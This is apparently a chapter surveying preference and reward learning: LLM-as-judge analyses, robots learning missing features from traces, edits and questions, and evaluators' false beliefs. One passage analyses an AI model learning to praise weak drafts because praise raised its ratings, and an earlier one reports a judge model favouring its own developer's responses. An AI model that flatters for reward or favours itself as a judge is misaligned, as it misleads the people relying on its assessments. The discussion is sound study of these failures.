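Developers often replace human annotators with language models, whose preferences need separate study. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, applied the autoencoder method to judgements by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs that people had also judged. People and models agreed on roughly 70 per cent of the pairs. GPT-5.1 and Claude were about six percentage points less favourable than people to responses that fulfilled harmful requests. All three models preferred concrete structures and measurable processes to flexibility and uncertainty, while people preferred the opposite. GPT-5.1 also chose responses from OpenAI, its own developer, 12 percentage points more often than people did.

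Only 18 of the 32 features had a reliable description. Networks trained directly to predict the judgements were much more accurate (0.81 against 0.61 for GPT-5.1, where 0.5 is guessing), but their internal features yielded at most six reliable descriptions. There seems to be a trade-off between predicting a judge's choices and explaining them.

Wedgwood and colleagues report larger differences for legal and academic advice on Reddit, where GPT-5.1's choices matched users' choices only about 30 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Either the model systematically picks what Reddit users reject, or somebody reversed one set of labels. Their finding that Reddit users favour informal academic advice while GPT-5.1 favours formal advice is therefore uncertain.

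### Why a predictive feature may not be the reason

Movva and colleagues state that their features correlate with choices and may not cause them. In Community Alignment, annotators showed a strong tendency to reject responses that mentioned sustainability. The example conversations suggest that they did so because sustainability had nothing to do with their questions. Hostility to environmental concerns seems a less likely explanation, since 75 per cent of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The method describes differences between responses without using the prompt, so it cannot directly represent irrelevance. A reward model trained on these labels might penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

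Features can also occur together. The method tests each feature separately and controls only for length, so it may credit one feature with another's effect. Movva and colleagues checked one case, and found that LMArena users disliked responses that avoided sexual content even after accounting for refusals. An experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar illustrates the risk for reward models. They generated preferences from a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. A reward model trained on data where the two qualities had a correlation of 0.6 was 67.8 per cent accurate on similar data, but 59.7 per cent accurate on data where the correlation was negative.

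Annotators' own explanations are a partial check on these features. For 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues used a language model to judge whether an annotator's written reason matched any of the features active in that pair. It did in 60.4 per cent of cases, compared with 33.3 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features. The features therefore have some connection with what people say they care about. But people are poor at describing their own reasoning, so a match does not prove that the feature caused the choice.

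Analysing a trained reward model shows what the model uses to score responses, which may include proxies that no annotator had in mind. For example, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) identifies features inside a reward model and the weight of each, such as a positive weight for offering guidance and support. To find out whether people object to sustainability itself, a developer would instead have to show them responses that differ only in that respect, including some where sustainability is relevant to the question.

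## Learning the missing feature by asking and being shown

A robot can ask a teacher who is present for more information, whereas a developer working from old preference labels has to guess why the annotators chose as they did. The teacher can move the robot's arm, answer a question, type a sentence or rearrange the table. Each of these settles only some of the doubts about what she wants.

### Feature traces

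In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, a robot asks for *feature traces* when the features in its model cannot account for a person's correction. To give a feature trace, the person moves the robot from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. For example, to teach a robot arm not to carry cups over a laptop, the person holds the arm above the laptop and then moves it away. She doesn't have to carry out the task, name the feature or assign it a value.

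A neural network with parameters $\psi$ then learns a function $\phi_\psi$ that gives each state a value between 0 and 1. Bobu and colleagues turn the traces into comparisons between two states, $s$ and $s'$. The label $y$ is 1 if $s$ came earlier in the same trace. It is 0.5 if both states are starting points of traces, or both are end points, because the feature should be about equally strong there. Training minimises

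$$L(\psi) = -\sum_{(s,s',y)} \Big[\,y \log P(s \succ s') + (1-y)\log\big(1 - P(s \succ s')\big)\Big],$$

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi_\psi(s)}}{e^{\phi_\psi(s)} + e^{\phi_\psi(s')}}.$$

This is the noisy-rational choice formula with the feature's strength in place of value. If the network gives 0.8 to an earlier state and 0.3 to a later one, $P$ is 62 per cent and the loss is 0.47. If the values are reversed, $P$ is 38 per cent and the loss is 0.97, so training pushes the values to fall along each trace. A comparison labelled 0.5 has the lowest loss when both values are equal, which puts all the traces on a common scale.

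A few traces provide many comparisons. A trace with 20 recorded states contains 190 ordered pairs, and ten such traces contain 1,900, plus 45 pairs of starting points and 45 pairs of end points. But the order alone does not show how quickly the feature's value falls. Values of 1, 0.9 and 0 fit the same order as 1, 0.1 and 0, although they imply different ideas of how close is too close.

Bobu and colleagues report that the network learned good features once it had enough traces, and that more traces made the features better and less dependent on the particular movements people supplied. Objectives that included the new feature also generalised better to other states than objectives a deep network learned directly from demonstrations, and the resulting paths received more approval. This is probably because a demonstration combines everything the person cares about, while a trace isolates one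 feature.

The method needs a teacher who knows what is missing and begins every trace where the feature is at full strength. If she starts one trace halfway across the table, training treats that point the same as one directly over the laptop. The network's inputs must also include the relevant information. When Ngui and colleagues tried to teach the network to avoid a laptop only when the robot was carrying an open cup, it learned to avoid the laptop with a closed cup as well, because its inputs did not show whether the cup was open.

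### A missing feature or a misplaced one

The network's inputs include the position of every object on the table, even those that don't matter. If the laptop never moved during the lesson, the network may have learned to avoid a fixed spot instead of the laptop. Once somebody moves the laptop, the person pushes the arm away from its new position. No known feature explains the push, so the robot requests a lesson about a feature it already has. Repeating this would fill the robot's model with near-duplicates, which could then pick up accidental correlations.

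Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a check for the robot to make before it asks:

1. Measure how far the object has moved since training, and call this $\Delta$.
2. Shift the planned path and the corrected path by the same amount, back to where the object used to be.
3. For each known feature, find the smallest push that would have changed the feature equally along the shifted paths.
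4. Compare this with the actual push, using the same measure of wasted effort as before, to get a coefficient $\hat\beta_\Delta$ for the feature.

If $\hat\beta_\Delta$ is high for some feature, that feature belongs to the object, and the robot moves it to the new position. If $\hat\beta_\Delta$ is low for every feature, the robot asks for traces of a new feature.

Lourenço and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated arm, a laptop and a vase. Near the laptop's new position, both known features were zero on the planned and corrected paths, so neither explained the person's push. On the shifted paths, the laptop feature fell from 20.13 to 18.6 and the vase feature stayed at zero. Keeping the vase feature unchanged required no push, so all of the person's effort counted as wasted for that feature. For the laptop feature, the smallest push that would produce the change matched the actual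 push, and the robot correctly moved this feature.

That is a single worked example, with pushes applied by a mouse cursor. The check assumes that each push concerns one feature and that the robot can tell which object moved, or try each object in turn. Designers have to set the threshold for a "high" coefficient by hand. Lourenço and colleagues argue that a low coefficient must come from a fault in the features, which overlooks that a clumsy push could also produce one.

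The robot can use the same calculation to guess how to treat an unfamiliar object. If a phone appears on the table, the robot can apply the laptop's feature to it and check the guess against the person's corrections.

### Variation as a sign of neglect

A robot's model may include the right feature without the right weight for it. For example, the coffee-carrying robot could not tell whether distance to the laptop mattered. Merker and colleagues developed *ambiguity-sensitive querying* to find such features and ask about them.

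The method assumes that people hold steady the features they attend to. If the tilt of the cup is nearly the same in ten demonstrations while the distance to the laptop varies widely, the robot should ask about the distance to the laptop. The robot computes the variance $\sigma_i^2$ of each feature across the demonstrations. To set a standard for what counts as wide, Merker and colleagues simulated a demonstrator for every possible subset of features, with a rationality coefficient of 80 for the features in the subset and zero for the rest. They drew ten demonstrations at random from each simulated demonstrator, 500 times, to obtain the typical variance of each feature when people attend to it and when they don't.

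The robot then compares every possible set $N$ of neglected features:

$$P(N \mid \sigma_1^2, \dots, \sigma_k^2) \;\propto\; P(N)\,\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\sigma_i^2 \mid o_i),$$

where $o_i$ states whether feature $i$ was attended to or neglected under that hypothesis. Suppose the observed variance in distance to the laptop is six times as probable if she neglected it. A robot with no prior leaning would then put the probability of neglect at 86 per cent.

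Features that matter to nobody also vary widely, so a language model (GPT-5.2) first removes them. The model is instructed to keep a feature only if ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable result, and to remove it when this is unclear. Removing features also leaves fewer sets to compare, since four features form 16 sets and 20 form over a million. However, this filtering disadvantages people with unusual preferences. If someone wants the arm to keep clear of a bowl that belonged to her grandmother, the robot will probably never ask about the bowl.

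The variance test can also be wrong about a feature that stayed constant because the lesson offered no chance to change it. The robot would count that feature as one the person attended to, because its variance is low.

When the robot has picked a feature, it states, for example, "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests more demonstrations that focus on that feature. Merker and colleagues suggest, as an extension, that the robot could ask directly whether the feature matters. The request for demonstrations changes what the robot may assume about the person's attention. In their model, each feature has a weight $\theta_i$ and its own rationality coefficient $\beta_i$. The weights are the same for the initial and extra demonstrations, but the coefficients differ. The neglected feature gets a low coefficient in the initial set and a high one in the extra set, and the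 other features get the reverse.

Suppose the high coefficient $\beta_i$ is 10. If the extra demonstrations fit best when the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ is 5 for the laptop, the weight $\theta_i$ is 0.5. If they fit best when the product is near zero, the robot concludes that the person is indifferent to the laptop rather than inattentive, because it assumes that she did as it asked.

In simulation, a demonstrator neglected one or two of four features in ten initial demonstrations, then gave as many as five more at the robot's request. When one feature was missing, the robot recovered the true objective better by asking about the feature diagnosed as missing than by asking about random ones. When two were missing, the advantage varied between pairs. There was less to gain when the demonstrator neglected height above the table, because paths that suited the other three features often suited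 this one too. The simulated demonstrator attended to whatever the robot requested, and only a study with people could test whether they would do the same.

### What the explanations changed

In Merker and colleagues' study, twelve people taught a real Franka arm by moving it by hand. The researchers told them all four aims: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from electronics and from people. In each of three conditions, each participant gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features. Depending on the condition, the arm asked for demonstrations without guidance, first performed the path it currently rated best (a *rollout*), or named the feature it was uncertain about.

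| | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Tasks in which people reported emphasising only other features | 4 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The reward is the true value of the paths that the learned objective selects, as a share of the range between the worst and best test paths. Explanations raised it by about 2 per cent of that range, while extra demonstrations of the other two kinds lowered it slightly. Explanations did significantly better than each alternative (p < 0.001).

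However, Merker and colleagues used separate coefficients for initial and extra demonstrations only in the explanation condition. When they treated all demonstrations alike, those given after an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017, much like the others. When they used separate coefficients in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Most of the gain thus seems to come from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations, and the study does not establish that explanations led people to give better ones.

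Merker and colleagues reply that the robot can assume a person is attending to a feature only if it has named that feature. This is a good reason to treat the extra demonstrations differently. But the robot needs only the diagnosis to discount the *initial* demonstrations for a neglected feature, and it has that before it asks anything. The study did not test this discounting separately, so some of the benefit might be available without an explanation.

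Each explanation led participants to let the features it didn't name vary more, as one would expect if they were concentrating on the named one. Watching a rollout was a poor way for people to find out what the robot lacked, since in more than a third of tasks they emphasised only features it already handled.

Naming a feature did not always prevent misunderstanding. In the task about distance to people, average distances were almost the same in all conditions, but the standard deviation between participants rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with an explanation. Some participants moved closer to show a safe working distance, while others kept as far away as they could. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the behaviour.

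Explanations did not significantly reduce workload (p = 0.48), and participants did not prefer them overall. Participants had to guide the same arm through the same motion in every condition, which may be why the effort hardly changed. Some of those who preferred the rollout liked having a concrete path they could repair. Others liked explanations because they could concentrate on one aspect of the task.

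The researchers always named the correct feature and had reminded participants of all four aims beforehand. The study therefore shows little about how well the variance test diagnoses real people's demonstrations, or whether a question can remind someone of a forgotten concern.

### Answers other than another demonstration

Four methods published in 2026 give the person something else to do.

| Method | What the person does | Doubt it can remove | What researchers measured |
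|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted comparison | picks one of two paths | how much a neglected feature matters | reward, workload and ratings, with 12 people |
| Language edit | types a correction | which features belong in the model and how broad they should be | reward, and ratings by 12 people |
| Environment edit | moves objects until the robot's motion is acceptable | which object a correction concerned | accuracy of the learned feature, without participants |
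| Edited inference | accepts or changes written conclusions about her choices | which of many differences decided a choice | prediction of new choices, in experiments with 450 and 449 people |

Merker and colleagues developed targeted comparisons because asking for more demonstrations burdens someone who has already struggled to demonstrate the feature. Their robot first forms a belief about the weights from the demonstrations. It then keeps the part about well-taught features, erases the part about neglected ones and pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. Without this step, it might have to use its early questions to undo a false conclusion.

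The robot then chooses the pair of paths whose answer should be most informative:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits, and the second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the weights $w$. Suppose two weights for distance to a person are equally probable, and she would pick path A with probability 90 per cent under one and 10 per cent under the other. Averaged over both weights, the probability is 50 per cent, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the weights would leave 0.47 bits, so the question yields 0.53 bits. If the two paths differed only in the tilt of the cup, both weights would predict the same answer and the question would yield nothing about distance.

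In simulation, correcting the initial belief raised the reward by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, compared with the standard method. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions. If the diagnosis wrongly listed a well-taught feature as neglected, the robot erased a correct weight and so started at a disadvantage.

The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on, then interpret her answer as if only that feature had influenced it. In the simulations with one neglected feature, this helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers contained no evidence about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant in the later study raised the same difficulty, being unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

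In that study, 12 people answered ten questions per task. The corrected belief and the explanation each improved the learned objective significantly, and they worked better together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and reduced workload (p = 0.002), unlike in the study with demonstrations. But people's rankings of the methods again showed no significant preference. Ratings of physical demand averaged 3.8, compared with 31.7 for participants in the earlier study who had moved the arm by hand. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the two groups. As before, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features.

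Comparisons and demonstrations don't change the list of features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a method that changes the list in response to typed corrections. When somebody writes "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. It then checks whether a feature should be broader, such as distance to all electronics rather than just the laptop, and removes features that seem irrelevant. FLEX sets the features' weights from demonstrations.

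In tests on seven kinds of faulty feature list in a small grid world, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored 0.59 when the task required a broader feature. A language model that rewrote the whole list in one step scored between 0.64 and 0.99, which suggests that dividing the work into separate operations made FLEX's results more reliable.

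Twelve people then corrected simulated arms over five rounds. They rated FLEX better at performing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences than the method that only adds features. But the researchers had chosen the preferences in advance, and these were common sense, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. FLEX also uses what people say only as evidence of which features matter, so a request to stay "even further" from the laptop would not change the weight it gives the laptop.

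With environment edits, the person changes the objects around the robot instead of its motion. Ngui and colleagues describe each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, so moving a laptop ten centimetres to the left has the same effect on the model as moving the hand ten centimetres to the right. One network can therefore learn from both kinds of correction. Rearranging objects can also express preferences that moving the robot cannot, such as keeping a cup on the table away from a laptop. In their virtual-reality system, a person can replace a full cup with an empty one to show that the contents matter.

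Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, address choices between texts or products, which can differ in thousands of ways at once. A language model lists reasons for choosing each of many options and condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy in moral dilemmas or emotional depth in films. After each choice, the person sees what the system would conclude about her, for instance that she likes emotionally deep films. She can accept or remove the conclusion, or in another version change its strength. The system then finds the weights that minimise

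$$-\sum_t \log P(\text{choice}_t \mid \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta - \bar\theta\|^2,$$

where $\bar\theta$ summarises her edits and $\mu$ sets their influence.

Restricting the model to the named dimensions improved its predictions of new choices in both experiments, and people's edits improved them further. The dimensions captured only 14 to 17 per cent of the variation between moral dilemmas, films or wines, and 6 per cent of the variation between chatbot answers. Much of the remaining variation probably matters to nobody, but a person who does care about some of it has no statement about it to edit.

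### Concerns with no counterpart in the model

These methods differ in how far they can go beyond the features they start with. Merker and colleagues' robots choose from a list someone supplies. Lourenço and colleagues' check moves existing features to new places. Feature traces can teach a robot a feature nobody has named, but only if the network can compute it from the robot's posture and the positions of objects. FLEX can write new features, but it depends on the objects and descriptions it receives.

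Better sensors would close some of these gaps, but they would not solve what John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, called the *pointers problem* in 2020. What people value depends on the things in their own mental picture of the world, many of which they never observe directly. It is unclear what, if anything, those things correspond to in a machine's model.

The supervisor at the crosswalk, for example, may care whether pedestrians feel respected. A robot could accurately predict every movement on the street with a model that contains only positions and speeds. Her feedback would then add weight to a proxy feature such as passing distance. If the robot asked her how much distance matters, her honest answer would not reveal that she cares about respect.

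Feature traces partly solve this problem, because she can demonstrate respect without defining it. She could guide the robot from a rude way of passing somebody to a considerate one, and the network would learn which positions and speeds matched her judgement. The learned feature is still only a proxy for respect. If people on campus come to see a wide detour as a sign that the robot is broken rather than polite, the feature will no longer match her judgement.

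It is even harder to say what a system should learn when a person cares about something that may not exist. Suppose a cemetery worker corrects a mowing robot because she does not want it to disturb the dead. Distance to the gravestones explains all her corrections until the cemetery removes the stones for repair. The robot could then keep away from the stones or from the ground where they stood. Its model contains both, so it can ask her which to avoid, but she may never have thought about it, and no measurement of the cemetery will show which one the robot must avoid to leave the dead undisturbed.

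## Telling a missing feature from a false belief, an error or a prejudice

If the campus supervisor refuses a crossing with one car nearby, a missing feature such as poor visibility would explain her answer, but so would a mistaken belief about the road or a slip of the thumb. Hwang and colleagues note that a yes-or-no preference carries at most one bit of information, so singling out one of the six explanations below can take three more answers, even with perfectly chosen questions.

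| Why she refused | What the system would wrongly learn | What would point to this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The crosswalk lies behind a bend, which the model omits | One car nearby is too many | She approves the same traffic where the view is clear |
| She thinks cars speed here, but the road has speed humps | Crossing this road is bad in itself | She approves after learning about the humps |
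| She thinks the robot needs ten seconds to cross, but it needs four | Cars must be very far away | She approves after watching it cross an empty road |
| She wanted it to wait for the car and then go, but could only answer yes or no | She doesn't want it to cross at all | She chooses "wait, then cross" once that is an option |
| She pressed the wrong button | Something about this crossing is bad | She reverses her answer at once and then sticks to it |
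| She has never thought about robots in traffic | She has a firm preference | Her answer keeps changing with the wording of the question |

Asking again is the easiest test, so it makes sense to start there. None of the tests is conclusive. If the robot mentions the speed humps and she then approves, she may have changed her belief about the road, or she may have taken the remark as a hint that she should approve. Several explanations can also be true at once.

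### False beliefs about how the world works

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether people's feedback changes with their beliefs when the goal stays the same. Their 211 participants, nearly all from Arizona State University, helped plan routes for an elf who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes. The participants saw the ground as either dry grass or ice. The researchers then told a random half of them that the ground was stable and the other half that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. The participants never saw the elf walk, so they couldn't learn from her falls.

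The two beliefs call for different routes. In the researchers' model of slippery ground, a step beside a hole carried a one-in-three chance of slipping towards it. The penalty for falling in was 100 points, and the penalty for an extra step elsewhere was 1 point. Avoiding one step beside a hole was therefore worth a detour of up to about 33 steps, whereas on stable ground any detour just lost points.

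Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip beside a hole, then gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two routes, corrected a route by dragging its points, and intervened by placing obstacles that forced the elf to replan from that point. The researchers measured how close the resulting routes came to the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground. The table shows the effect of the "stable" message compared with the "slippery" one, in standard deviations.

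| Effect of the "stable" message | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| On how likely a slip seemed | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| On feedback, through that belief | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| On feedback, by other routes | −0.48 | −0.66 |

The last two rows add up to a shift of about one standard deviation towards less cautious feedback, whichever ground people saw. These figures pool comparisons, corrections and interventions, and Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three. This does not prove that the effects are equal, but it makes it doubtful that a designer could avoid the problem by switching from one kind of feedback to another.

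The total effect is better supported than its division into two parts, because the researchers assigned the messages at random but could only measure the beliefs. They meant the messages to describe the ground without telling people what to do, but one began with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL!", so some participants may have just followed those instructions. A single five-point rating is also a rough measure of belief, and some of the effect in the last row may have passed through beliefs that it didn't capture.

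No participant was wrong about the ground, since the elf never walked on it. The study shows that people's feedback depends on what they believe, but it doesn't measure how often real evaluators are mistaken. When they are, a learner that assumes everyone knows the ground is stable will infer that people who avoid the edges prefer longer routes. Watching the system act may not correct people's mistaken beliefs because, as Shaheen and colleagues point out, a cautious person may prevent the action that would prove her wrong.

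### False beliefs about what the system can do

An evaluator's doubts about the system itself may be justified, in which case the system shouldn't discount them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver. But if an evaluator chooses it because she assumes perfect driving, and training on her answers produces a slightly unsteady car, the car may go over the edge. She should judge each route by how well the car will actually drive after training.

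To test whether such beliefs affect preferences, the researchers had people compare 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. Before the comparisons, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. After attention checks excluded 113 of 259 people, the researchers balanced the groups at 46 each.

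People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. People who saw no video did not differ significantly from either group. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The videos may have influenced which answers those were, so the groups may not have been fully comparable.

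Dandekar and colleagues also simulated evaluators who misjudged how often a robot would move at random. When the robot had perfect control, an evaluator who expected random moves half the time reduced its average score from 7.9 to 3.5. When the robot did move at random half the time, an evaluator who expected perfect control reduced the score from −7.4 to −8.5. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness tested. The exception was 10 per cent, where the robot scored 3.1 with an evaluator who expected no random moves and 1.5 with an accurate one.

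They recommend telling evaluators about a system's known limitations and regularly showing them its latest behaviour. At the crosswalk, the robot could demonstrate a crossing on an empty road. If it does need ten seconds to cross, the supervisor was right to refuse, and the robot needs a more accurate crossing time in its task model rather than a new preference in its objective.

### Options the evaluator never had

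A system also has to assume which options the evaluator was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

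The same mistake can occur at the crosswalk. Suppose the robot considers two objectives equally probable.

| Possible objective | Cross now | Wait for the car, then cross | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes crossing near cars | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| She dislikes crossing at all | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The supervisor can only approve crossing now or make the robot stay put. In the noisy-rational choice model with $\beta = 1$, she refuses with 95 per cent probability under either objective, so her refusal is not evidence for one over the other. If the robot wrongly assumes that she could also have told it to wait, it calculates the probability of her refusal as 12 per cent under the first objective and 91 per cent under the second, in which she dislikes crossing at all. Its belief in the second objective rises from 50 to 88 per cent after one refusal and to 98 per cent after another. It would then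 stay at the kerb even when the road was empty.

Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of mismatch between the options a person had and those a robot assumed, with 24 cases of each. The median loss was zero for every kind, so many mismatches did not make the robot's behaviour worse. They also proved that the losses cancel out on average if the person would choose the same option from either set and each mismatch is as likely as its reverse.

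One kind of mismatch caused an average loss of 2.06, compared with 0.23 for the next worst. In these cases, the person and the robot's model each had options that the other lacked, and the best option existed only in the robot's model. The person's choice could then be the worst of the options the robot considered, in which case the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes such a reversal less likely. This does not help at the crosswalk, where the robot went wrong because it assumed an option the supervisor didn't have. Adding a "wait, then cross" button would solve the problem.

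### Recovering values from mistaken feedback

If a system knew what an evaluator believed, it could treat her feedback as a judgement of the behaviour she thought she saw. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. A system that modelled this illusion could learn from their approval that grasping is good.

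In Lang and Forré's model, a behaviour $\xi$ has true feature strengths $\lambda_i(\xi)$, while the evaluator sees an observation $o$ and believes the strengths to be $\epsilon_i(o)$. Her values $R_i$ are the same in both cases:

$$\text{feedback}(o) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\,R_i, \qquad \text{true value}(\xi) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\xi)\,R_i$$

The supervisor approved a crossing because her camera didn't show the cyclist behind a parked van. Suppose the only features are making a delivery and endangering a cyclist, and she rates this crossing 2. She believes the features' strengths are 1 and 0, so a delivery is worth 2 to her. She rates another crossing, with a cyclist in plain view, −8. Here she believes both strengths are 1, so endangering a cyclist is worth −10 to her. The system can then work out that the first crossing, where both strengths were actually 1, was also worth −8 to her, even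 though she approved it.

Without the second crossing, her feedback would contain no information about cyclists, and a system could give any weight to endangering them, even a positive one. The system can recover her values if the true features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features she believed she saw. Lang and Forré call a model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity of this kind. In their example, an evaluator misses a security flaw in a piece of code. Adding a second piece in which she does notice a flaw is enough to recover her values, although she still misjudges the first.

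The basic result requires exact numerical feedback and full knowledge of the evaluator's features and beliefs. Lang and Forré relax the second requirement by allowing a broader model that can represent everything the true one can. If the broader model is also complete, it recovers the same values. But broadening a model never reduces the ambiguity and may increase it. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not yet tested this experimentally. The approach depends on those representations containing the evaluator's concepts, so it does not remove the problem of missing features.

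### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour can separate what a person wants from how irrationally she pursues it. They describe a person by a reward $R$, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$, and for any reward, some planner produces that behaviour.

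Suppose the supervisor always approves crossings with a clear view and always refuses blind ones. At least four accounts fit perfectly.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Safe deliveries | She does what serves her aim |
| Collisions | She always does the opposite of what serves her aim |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed rule |
| To press exactly the buttons she presses | She does what serves her aim |

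All four accounts predict the same answer at every crosswalk, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay that draws on this result, compares the situation with physics, where choosing between two theories with identical predictions makes no practical difference. The choice does matter for preferences, because a robot that adopted the second account as its objective would try to cause collisions.

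Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, does not work here. The second account reverses both the reward and the planner, which takes very little extra code, so it is about as simple as the first. The third and fourth can be simpler still, because they don't have to describe any biases. These results hold for any "reasonable" programming language, though what counts as reasonable is an open question. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that any account people would accept as sensible is complicated.

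People nevertheless constantly judge each other's wishes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they cannot have learned from observation alone. The practical methods also rely on such assumptions. The noisy-rational choice model with a positive coefficient is based on the assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which rules out the second account. The questions that separate neglect from indifference rely on the assumption that people attend to whatever the robot names.

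*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how researchers estimated tennis players' beliefs about their serves by assuming that the players wanted to win. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) deals with feedback from several experts of unknown reliability. A reward and its exact opposite can fit such data equally well, so the method finds the right one by assuming that most of the experts are reliable. Assumptions like these can be quite safe, as when we assume that a supervisor doesn't want collisions.

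### Predicting a reaction and endorsing it

A system that correctly identifies what influences an evaluator should not necessarily act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A shop could use those digits to predict sales, but nobody would want a shopping assistant to buy more expensive wine because of them.

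Visibility is easy to classify as a missing feature because it affects whether people get hurt, and the supervisor would defend her concern for it if asked. A harmless courtesy, such as pausing before joining a footpath, may not make anyone safer, but it takes only a few seconds, and the fact that people like it is reason enough to include it.

Flattery is harder to classify. Suppose a writer gives an AI assistant higher ratings when it praises her drafts. If praise enters the objective, the assistant will learn to praise weak drafts too. Part of the problem may be her false belief that the praise is an honest assessment. In Lang and Forré's model, the system should then attribute her ratings to honesty. If she knows the praise is empty and still wants cheering up, the praise is closer to a courtesy. One way to tell which applies is to show her what the system has inferred and let her remove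 it, as people could in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments.

That test fails when the feedback comes from hostility. Suppose the supervisor refuses crossings when people from a particular ethnic group are standing at the far kerb. The refinement algorithm would add ethnicity as readily as visibility, because it checks only whether a feature improves its predictions. The supervisor might well approve of this inference if she saw it. The people at the kerb would suffer the consequences, but they can't give the system feedback.

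The case for deferring to evaluators is that they often know more than designers do. A designer who filtered out feedback that seemed irrational would have discarded the supervisor's refusals at blind crosswalks. Filtering also gives developers power over other people's preferences, and they have no agreed standard to apply. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

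The case for filtering feedback rests on the harm to people who give none and on the impossibility result, since deferring to evaluators is not neutral either. A system that treats everything an evaluator does as what she wants has adopted the fourth account in the table, in which slips and false beliefs become goals. Any system that learns from people must therefore decide which of their reactions count. It seems better to defer on matters that mainly affect the evaluator, once she understands them, and to filter where the burden falls on others and she can give no reason that they could be expected to accept. Many cases will fall between the two.

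Keeping the feedback model separate from the objective helps, because a system can then predict a reaction without adopting it as a goal, but this separation isn't enough. The campus robot's planner penalizes routes that take up the supervisor's time, so if the robot predicts that she will refuse its requests near certain people, it will choose routes that avoid them. The university would have to exclude such refusals from the penalty or send those requests to another supervisor.

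Deleting the feature from the data isn't enough either, because other features may then act as proxies for it. If the feature missing on the avenues had been the ethnicity of bystanders rather than visibility, the supervisor's hostility would have distorted the weight on speed. A safer method is to include the feature when estimating the weights and then set its weight to zero before the robot acts. This requires the system to record people's ethnicity, which they may reasonably object to.

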